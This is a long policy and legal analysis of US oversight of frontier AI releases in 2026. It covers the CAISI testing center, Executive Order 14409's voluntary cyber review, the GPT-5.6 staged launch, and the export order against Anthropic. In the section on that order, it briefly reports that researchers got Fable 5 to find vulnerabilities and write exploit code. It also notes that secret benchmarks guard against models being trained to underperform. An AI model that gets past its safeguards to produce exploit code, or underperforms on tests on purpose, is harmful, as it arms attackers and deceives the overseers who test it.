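An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on November 8, 2026, found that the center had no permanent director, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In July, Transformer had estimated the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, because it included half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Bills and drafts in the House would authorize more, from $20 million in the AI Security and Innovation Act to $100 million in a broader draft by Representatives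 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

The center lost two directors in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since then while still running NIST.

The halt to publication began in June but was not complete at first, and the center still released its assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let it publish "to the extent possible" because other researchers and businesses use the results. Part of Khanna's complaint in August was that the center had dropped its results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models,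 although the administration's own AI Action Plan included instructions for the center to study both.

The center still publishes guidance. In early December, NIST was inviting comments on the center's draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model. Such guidance can help companies run better tests, but the public can't learn from it whether a particular model is safe. Publication matters more for the center than for a regulator because the center cannot order a company to fix a model. A public warning can at least deter customers or prompt questions from Congress.

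The center's staff have also come under closer White House direction. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

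Critics of the change fear that political appointees could soften or bury findings that embarrass the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others think working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

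Events earlier in 2026 lend some support to both views. The White House had already removed one director and the administration had restricted the center's reports, so the fear of interference is reasonable. But both happened while the center's staff still answered to the Commerce Department, so being there had not protected them. The center had also lacked influence. It appears to have tested Anthropic's new model only days before the June export order, and Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision. Staff who work beside the president's advisers may at least be listened to, but they would still have no power to block a model, because Kratsios and Cairncross don't have that power themselves.

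### The May draft of Executive Order 14409

President Trump nearly signed an earlier version of the order in late May. The White House had invited technology executives to an Oval Office signing ceremony, then canceled it after a night of lobbying against the order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) names Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and former White House AI czar David Sacks among the opponents. Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to slow the country in its race with China.

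Accounts differ on whether the draft would have made the review mandatory, but its text, as Lennett quotes it, would not have. Under the draft, developers "would be able to" give the government access to their models, and a separate sentence ruled out mandatory licensing. The final order has the same permissive wording and the same sentence on licensing. Some officials had publicly compared the plan to the FDA's approval of drugs, which may explain why people thought the review would be mandatory.

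The main change was the length of the review. The draft let developers provide access for up to 90 days before they released a model to trusted partners, and the June order reduced this to 30. The shorter period limits how long a review can delay a participating company's plans, but it also leaves testers less time to find problems in a model that may behave differently in long, complicated tasks than in short ones.

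### The classified benchmark

Section 3 of the order gave three agencies 60 days, until August 1, 2026, to set up the review: the Treasury Department, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The Commerce Department takes part only as a consultant, through the director of NIST. The order does not name the testing center, even though the center had been testing models before release for nearly two years.

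Under section 3(a), the agencies develop a classified benchmark that measures how well models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, the head of CISA and other defense officials, the NSA's director decides whether a model meets that threshold.

The wording leaves some doubt about what the director determines. The preceding sentence in the order is about the threshold, so "such a determination" could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. Lennett reads it as covering decisions about which models qualify, while Budd reads the director's power as deciding when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Lennett's reading fits the rest of the order better, because section 3(b) lets a developer ask whether its own model qualifies, and someone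 has to answer.

The threshold measures only cyber ability. A model that is poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would fall outside this review, though CAISI could still test it under an agreement.

The secrecy also makes it hard for a company to know whether its model meets the federal threshold. State laws in California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a number a developer can calculate for itself. According to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026), the public may never learn the federal threshold, so a company with a strong cyber model would have to ask the government. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, though, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them.

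### Thirty days and the trusted partners

Section 3(b) directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. The framework also lets them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

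The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer ten. The period comes before a small group of outside organizations gets the model, which can be weeks or months before the public launch. The White House text refers to "other" trusted partners, which suggests that the government is meant to be the first trusted partner. The text sets no standard that a model must pass, provides for no decision at the end of the period and gives officials no way to extend it.

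Early access is mainly meant to help defenders. A model that can find software flaws can help the software's owners fix them before criminals have a similar tool. The order therefore ties the choice of partners to the security of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help organizations with small security budgets, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A long delay would undermine this goal because defenders would also have to wait.

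Developers have their own reasons to be cautious about sharing a covered model, which is a valuable trade secret. The order calls for protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, but leaves the details to a framework that the administration has not published. Under Section 5(c), nobody can use the order to enforce a right against the government in court. If an official leaked a model's design, the developer would have to sue under a signed agreement or some other law. The Congressional Research Service also points out that a collection of sensitive model data in federal systems would attract hackers.

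### What section 3(c) rules out

Section 3(c) provides that section 3 gives agencies no power to make developers get a license, a permit or any other advance clearance before they build a new AI model or make it available to others. An agency therefore could not cite the order as authority to block the release of a covered model. If it tried, a court would probably need only that provision to reject the attempt.

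The sentence, however, limits only what the order itself authorizes. Agencies can still use their powers under other laws, which Section 5(a) explicitly preserves. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic later in June was therefore consistent with the order, even though it restricted two models far more severely than any voluntary review could.

The order meets only one part of the five-part test for a release gate, which is identifying the kind of model it covers. It does not require developers to submit those models, and the NSA director determines only whether a model is covered, not whether it may be released. A company that releases a model early breaks no rule that a court could enforce. Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize computer crimes involving AI, but it targets people who use AI to break into systems or commit fraud, and it creates no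 new offense for releasing a model.

The order drew criticism for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders said it "does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called its voluntary nature a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use the framework to gain more control over developers. Sanders's description is closer to the order's text, but Thierer's concern is about how officials will behave, which can't be determined from the text.

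### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) required the Treasury Department to work with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2, 2026. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, and help decide which to fix first and how to distribute patches. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

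The clearinghouse coordinates the reporting of software flaws, which testing alone does not do. If a new model finds a thousand flaws in widely used software during its review, someone has to tell the right people, in the right order, before that model or a similar one becomes widely available. Several teams may also waste time reporting the same flaw separately. A good clearinghouse could make a release safer without delaying it, but it would have no power to hold a release until late patches were ready.

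When the order came out, Latham & Watkins noted that it did not settle whether the public could obtain reports submitted to the clearinghouse under the Freedom of Information Act, or whether regulators could use them against the company that submitted them. A bank that reported a serious weakness in its own systems might risk a lawsuit. The order also relies on existing funds, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had made no specific request for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

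### One model, day by day

Suppose a developer has built Heron, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The developer plans to give it to a few banks and security firms on day 46 and sell it to the public on day 76. The table shows Heron's progress through the review. The 30-day maximum comes from the order, and the other dates are invented.

| Day | If the developer takes part | If the developer declines at this step |
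|---|---|---|
| 1 | It asks the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model. | No review begins, and the company may release Heron whenever it likes. |
| 15 | The NSA director determines that Heron passes the threshold. | The company may reject the finding, which puts no duty on it in any case. |
| 16 | Government testers get access to Heron. | Testers have to wait for the launch, unless the company shares Heron with CAISSI. |
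| 30 | The company and the government agree on a list of trusted partners. | The company chooses its own partners. |
| 40 | Testers report that Heron broke into a well-defended practice network, and officials ask for another month. | The company keeps to its schedule. |
| 46 | The 30 days have ended, and the partners receive Heron. | The company can bring this date forward or skip the partners altogether. |
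| 76 | The public can buy access to Heron. | The company can choose another date, since the order sets no interval between partners and the public. |

The wait between day 1 and day 15 could easily be longer, because the order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered. A busy NSA might take two months. A company that wanted to cooperate would then have to choose between postponing its launch and going ahead without an answer, and either would be lawful.

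Day 40 matters most for public safety, because officials now know that Heron is dangerous and the company has refused to wait. They can warn the trusted partners, pass the flaws Heron found to the clearinghouse, or appeal to the company's executives. To stop the release, they need a power from another law, such as the Commerce Department's power to control exports, and the test results might help them justify using it. A careful developer would therefore try to negotiate limits on how the government may use the results before handing over Heron on day 16. If it failed to get them, it would have a reason not to take part.

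The company might also plan to publish Heron's weights without giving the model to any partners first. The order counts its 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, so it is unclear when the government's access would begin without such a release. The framework could set a different starting date for open-weight models, but the company could still decline the review and publish.

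## When a voluntary review works like a requirement

Critics of the Trump administration argue that AI developers in the United States already effectively need federal approval to release a model, although no statute requires it. Their main evidence is from summer 2026, when federal officials asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model, and OpenAI reportedly got their approval before releasing it to the public. If developers treat such requests as orders, the review under Executive Order 14409 is mandatory in practice, even though the order calls it voluntary.

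The argument has three premises:

1. Officials ask a developer to delay a model or to limit who can use it.
2. Refusing would cost the developer more than complying.
3. The developer complies for that reason.

If all three premises are true, the model's release depends on the officials' consent. The third premise is the hardest to prove, because a company may hold a model back for its own reasons, such as finding a safety problem or agreeing with the officials that banks and hospitals should get the model first. The first premise also limits the conclusion, since officials who make requests about only a few models control at most the release of those few.

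### The GPT-5.6 launch

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in late June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 24, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). By the next day, Altman had sent employees a memo saying the launch would be limited. He wrote that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would seek a more sustainable approach for later releases.

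The limited preview began on June 26, and accounts differ on how much control officials had over who could take part. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's milder announcement described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which does not necessarily mean that officials approved them. The Next Web (2026) put the number of approved partners at roughly 20 and called the preview the first launch of an American frontier model under a government-managed access list.

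The Commerce Department's testing center, then called CAISI, evaluated the model during the preview. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer the center's questions, and Quartz (2026) lists coding, biology and cybersecurity among the abilities that had drawn officials' attention. On July 7 a source confirmed that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the approval, which its article *OpenAI gets US approval for broad GPT-5.6 rollout, Axios reports* (2026) attributed to the Commerce Department. OpenAI set the public launch for July 9, which was 13 days after the preview began.

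Executive Order 14409 does not explain this episode well, because the agencies had not yet finished the framework it called for. The order's 30-day period also comes before trusted partners receive a model, whereas the officials here delayed the later expansion of access from those partners to the public.

The first premise holds in this case because OpenAI itself said that it limited the launch at the government's request. Altman called the change "bad news" on social media, so the company would evidently have launched more widely without the request. Its motive for agreeing is less certain. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to disable two models, and OpenAI's executives almost certainly knew about it. But a source told Axios that OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before that order. Fear of similar treatment therefore cannot explain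 why the cooperation began, though it may explain why OpenAI accepted a smaller launch.

OpenAI said a limited preview offered the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It apparently expected that refusing to limit the release would delay the wide launch longer. It also hoped for "a repeatable process for future model releases", according to the announcement excerpt in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. A company that wants a good relationship with officials over many launches has a reason to give way on one of them, even if nobody threatens it.

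### Who gets early access

The government's role soon extended beyond one launch. On July 17, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which organizations could use new frontier models from Anthropic and OpenAI (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Anthropic had previously chosen who could use its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar program called Daybreak. Both companies now reportedly needed government approval for their partner lists under a federal program called Gold Eagle.

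The White House replied that participation was "voluntary". That reply and CNBC's report can both be accurate if a company is free to leave the program but needs approval for each partner while it remains. Executive Order 14409 lets developers work with the government to choose trusted partners, but it does not give officials a veto over the choice.

Control over early access is a smaller power than control over public release, but it can matter a great deal to the organizations affected. A security firm that gets a strong model a month early can find and fix flaws that its rivals don't know about. A bank that officials leave off the list has to defend itself with older tools. Under a published rule, the bank could at least learn why it was left out and whether a competitor had met the same standard.

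### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework in early August. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed this on August 3 without describing the contents, and the White House planned to discuss the framework with industry partners the next day. On September 10, CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it.

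The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it. Nobody had said publicly which models it covered or who had access to its text. It was also unclear whether a participating company could still share its models with other governments, which matters in practice to any developer that also works with the testers at Britain's AI Security Institute.

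The companies at the August meeting presumably know at least the main terms. Several senators had to write to the administration for basic information, which suggests Congress had not received a full account. A developer that was not invited is even worse off, because it might build a model the framework covers without knowing what officials expect.

The secrecy also makes it hard to prove or disprove that the review is a requirement in practice. If a company declined the review and launched on schedule without consequences, that would be strong evidence that the framework is voluntary in practice. But outsiders who don't know which models it covers, or when a given review started, would struggle to recognize such a case. The best-documented refusal is still Anthropic's over Fable 5 in June, but it came before the framework existed.

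### A public policy of self-policing

The administration's public position in the autumn was that the industry should regulate itself. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leading AI companies signed on September 29, calls for "four layers of controls and auditing" but gives no government official a say over model releases. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that these layers include outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. President Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing".

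*AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that by October 20 the leading companies were creating a national structure to govern themselves. This structure would be partly redundant if officials already decided when every frontier model could be released. But the accord mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so the companies signed it knowing that the government might impose requirements later.

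Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start" when he signed it. On November 30 he published an essay suggesting that the government should have authority to block the training or release of a model. He wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, dismissed the plan as a way for large companies to burden small ones. Amodei's position counts against the view that the government can already block releases, because his company has felt the most federal pressure and he still thinks other developers are free to ignore the current arrangement.

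### The argument for calling it licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that these practices amount to licensing. He set out the reasoning for the Center in August, and his October 13 article in Lawfare, a legal publication, has the phrase "de facto AI model licensing system" in its title. He accepts that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that together they did. Officials now set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets it early and decide when the public can have it, which are the main things a licensing agency does.

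Conner treats the June order against Anthropic as the penalty that makes the system work, calling it an implicit threat to every later frontier model. He also points to an earlier dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over a contract for AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed its own contract a day after the government acted against Anthropic. Conner thinks OpenAI drew a lesson from both events. This is plausible, but he is inferring what executives were thinking, and his inference leaves open how they would have responded to the GPT-5.6 request if Anthropic's models had stayed online.

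Conner worries more about abuse. In one of his hypothetical cases, an administration uses secret rules to give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. In another, it holds up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases show why the lack of published criteria matters even to people who think officials handled GPT-5.6 sensibly. Still, Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

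An unnamed AI executive told Politico that the result was "a de facto European-style licensing regime", according to The Next Web. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser in the Biden administration, described an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved, according to PYMNTS. Before the GPT-5.6 request, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) had already described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

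The most direct claim came in December, when VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He added that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". If officials rejected models that their makers wanted to release, Conner's description would be close to right. But VandeHei names no model or company and does not explain what "rejected" means. The models that officials pulled back may simply be Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

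### The argument against the label

The legal objection is that no statute authorizes a licensing system, and Just Security expected courts to stop one immediately. The objection is correct about the law, but it only partly answers Conner, who is describing what companies do, because a court can stop an unlawful permit process only if somebody sues.

A better objection is that a license requirement applies to every company in a market, including those that dislike the regulator, while the informal system depends on conversations with a few American developers, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic. The informal system did not stop the Chinese company Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 ten days before OpenAI limited its own launch. An American startup with no federal contracts or contacts in Washington might also release a model before anyone thought to ask it not to.

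Companies also delay models without being asked. Amodei confirmed in his November essay that Anthropic had recently pushed back its release schedule and postponed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their most powerful internal models were no longer safe to release. Someone who saw only the late launch might credit the government with the company's own decision.

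"De facto gate" describes the GPT-5.6 launch better than "licensing", which is too strong, though calling it a gate rests partly on a guess about OpenAI's motive. An applicant for a license normally knows which rules apply and gets a decision it can challenge, and OpenAI had neither assurance in June. The company wanted a wide release, officials asked for a narrow one, and the public waited until officials were satisfied. Reports about partner lists suggest that Anthropic was in a similar position over early access. Neither episode shows that an ordinary developer needs federal consent.

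### The cryptography request

A request from the NSA is a useful comparison because the companies may not have complied. On December 3, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. The agency also wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). Neither company had confirmed the request at that point.

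Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models, and had reported them to the government. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

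If the NSA asked for a pause and the companies kept working without consequences, then at least some federal requests are truly optional, but the evidence is too thin to say that this happened. VandeHei reported on December 6 that the administration had asked the labs to pause but that it was unclear whether all of them did. Two days later the NSA was disputing the reports (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). A company could also pause without saying so publicly.

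The companies did go along with much of what the government seems to have wanted. They consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, and they limited who could see the findings, much like the small team in the reported request. Doing so also served their own interests, because a leak could help criminals attack the companies' systems along with everyone else's.

A company can also refuse a research pause more easily than a launch delay. A model's launch is public, but officials may not know what a few mathematicians are doing inside a company. The export order against Anthropic worked by cutting off users, which would have less effect on a project with no outside users. Even a clear refusal in December would therefore be weak evidence of whether OpenAI could safely have refused in June.

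### When a request becomes unlawful coercion

The government may ask a company to do something, argue for it and criticize the company for saying no. But the First Amendment forbids officials from using threats to suppress speech they could not lawfully ban. The Supreme Court made this distinction in *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963).

Rhode Island created a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission sent book distributors notices naming titles it considered objectionable for readers under 18. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them it could recommend prosecutions. It also gave its lists to the local police, and an officer usually visited a distributor soon afterward to ask what he had done about the listed books. One large wholesaler stopped filling orders for those books and sent his unsold copies back to the publishers.

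The state argued that the commission only gave advice, since it could not punish anyone itself. The Court rejected this argument 8–1. Justice William Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The wholesaler's compliance was not voluntary in any meaningful sense, and the commission had set up a system of censorship without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

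The Court returned to the subject in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that after a school shooting in 2018, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's and offered to be lenient about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that the alleged conduct, if it occurred, violated the First Amendment. Vullo could enforce insurance law against Lloyd's, but she could not use that power to punish the NRA's advocacy.

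Lower courts had developed four factors for telling persuasion from coercion, and the Supreme Court treated them as useful guides. No single factor is decisive. The table applies them to the GPT-5.6 request.

| Factor | The GPT-5.6 request |
|---|---|
| The official's wording and tone | OpenAI publicly described a request, which favors the government. |
| The official's power over the company | The Commerce Department had used its export powers against a competitor two weeks earlier, which favors OpenAI. |
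| Whether the company understood the words as a threat | OpenAI said it agreed because this was the best path to a wide launch, which could support either side. |
| Whether the official mentioned harmful consequences | OpenAI's announcement describes none, which favors the government. |

On the public record, OpenAI would have a weak claim that it was coerced over GPT-5.6, though an email in which an official mentioned what happened to Anthropic could change that. The claim would also be harder to make because both Supreme Court cases concerned speech, and lawyers disagree about whether releasing a model counts as speech. The government would argue that it was protecting national security and had no interest in what the model said. A threat to use an export power for its proper purpose is also harder to challenge than a threat to misuse one.

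### Why companies that comply rarely sue

In both cases, the lawsuit came from a party hurt by another business's decision to comply. Publishers brought *Bantam Books* after the wholesaler stopped selling their titles, and the NRA sued after Lloyd's stopped doing business with it. The wholesaler and Lloyd's had ended their conflict with the officials by complying, and suing would have risked reopening it.

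An AI developer has even less reason to go to court. OpenAI's delay lasted 13 days, and a judge might have needed longer to hear the first serious arguments. Once officials dropped their objection, the case would probably have been moot, unless OpenAI could show that it was likely to happen again. The company would also have had to describe its model's dangerous abilities to a court while trying to persuade customers that the model was safe.

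An informal request gives a company little to challenge. Suits against federal agencies usually require a final decision with legal consequences, and a phone call from a cabinet secretary may have none. Companies do fight formal measures. Anthropic, for example, has been in federal court over the Pentagon's attempt to label it a "supply chain risk". That label is an official act with a clear target, so a judge can examine the reasons for it.

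*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) would be an obstacle for customers who lost access, even though they might seem better placed to sue, as the publishers were in *Bantam Books*. In *Murthy*, several social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into removing their posts. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the users lacked standing, the right to bring the case. They could not show that the government had caused their losses, because the platforms had started to restrict similar posts before most of the contacts with officials. A customer shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face the same objection, because OpenAI was cooperating with the administration before the order against Anthropic.

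## Existing powers that can stop a model, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic

If a company won't cooperate, officials need a statute that authorizes them to give it an order. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline worldwide. The order was the closest the federal government had come to blocking a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether the law supported it, and the department withdrew it before a court settled the question.

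### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners who defend software could use it. A reliable way around Fable 5's safeguards might therefore have given any customer abilities that Anthropic meant to reserve for those partners.

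Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to the administration, officials then asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The order required a license before Anthropic gave foreign nationals access to either model anywhere in the world, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

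The letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans, but the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore shut off both models for everyone and left its older models running.

The two sides described the danger very differently. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which exposed minor flaws that other public models could also find. It later reported that all eight other models it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit code. David Sacks, quoted by Rozenshtein, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

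Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control office, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Anthropic's tests are the more detailed evidence, but they cover only the examples in Amazon's report, so officials may have feared that the same technique would work on more dangerous tasks.

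More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). On June 26 he partly lifted it in a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use the model again. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also kept the right to change the list "at any time".

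He withdrew the whole order on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic said it blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The order helped secure a voluntary commitment, from Anthropic alone, to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

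In a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026), Lutnick wrote that his Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The department can require licenses for exports, but no statute gives it the job of approving AI models.

### How an export rule can reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. For a company to need a license, three things must be true:

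1. The regulations cover the item, which can be a physical product, software or "technology", meaning certain technical information.
2. The company is exporting the item, or someone is moving it between foreign countries or to a new user within one.
3. A published rule or a notice to the company requires a license for that transaction.

Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States has exported it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". A California chipmaker that shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer in its own laboratory may need the same license as if it had mailed them to India. The rule does not cover releases to American citizens or permanent residents.

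Most license requirements come from published lists, but BIS can also impose one privately by sending a company an "is informed" letter. The letter requires a license for a specified export and takes effect without a public rulemaking. According to Just Security, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but the breadth of the June order was unprecedented because it covered every foreign national worldwide.

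The letter cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Neither was the rule about weapons of mass destruction that Just Security had expected before the letter became public. One is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in a "military-intelligence end use" in certain countries. The text published by BIS lists China, Russia, Venezuela and several others. Under that text, officials will review license applications with a presumption of denial, so a company that receives such a letter should expect to be refused a license.

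The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817, sets up a process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and directs the commerce secretary to control their export. It also allows the secretary to use interim controls, such as informing a person that a license is required.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considered the authority at least plausible on its face. The regulations cover intangible technology, the deemed-export rule applies to foreigners inside the country, and BIS can act by letter. But nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. The Biden administration issued a rule in January 2025 controlling exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, so BIS had no published control on models to enforce in June 2026.

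### Whether answering a prompt is an export

When a customer in Paris sends a question to Fable 5, the model runs on a server and sends back an answer, but the customer never receives a copy of the model. Whether the order is legal depends largely on whether this exchange counts as an export, which depends on what the government says it is controlling.

Model weights are the easiest case for the government because a company that sends them abroad has clearly transferred something. But a control on weights would have let almost all of Anthropic's customers keep their access, since the weights stay on servers the company controls. It would mainly have affected foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried officials.

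The government still has to show that the models count as technology, which the regulations define as information required for the development, production or use of another item. A blueprint for a missile part clearly fits that definition. Mayer Brown points out that the June letter did not identify any item that needs Fable 5 or Mythos 5 for its development, production or use.

Access to a running model is much harder to fit into the rules. A deemed export requires a "release", which under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016) covers inspection that "reveals" technology or source code to a foreign person, and spoken or written exchanges of either. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that a customer who reads Fable's answers has seen neither the weights nor the code. BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

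The government's best reply is based on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers can transfer much of what a model can do, access to the model might count as a slow release of it.

The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model one. This argument is persuasive for foreigners inside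 the United States but weaker for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export, although a Fable customer does not receive even object code.

BIS's earlier advice to companies also favored Anthropic. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the export regulations, as long as no controlled software or technology was transferred. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that foreign customers use on an American server without downloading them. Mayer Brown found these opinions still posted on BIS's website in June 2026.

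Members of Congress also seem to think BIS lacks authority over remote access to controlled items. On January 12, 2026, the House voted 369–22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that authority (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026). Its supporters mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips. Congress would hardly need to pass the bill if BIS already had the authority, but courts give limited weight to unfinished bills because members may vote for one simply to remove doubt.

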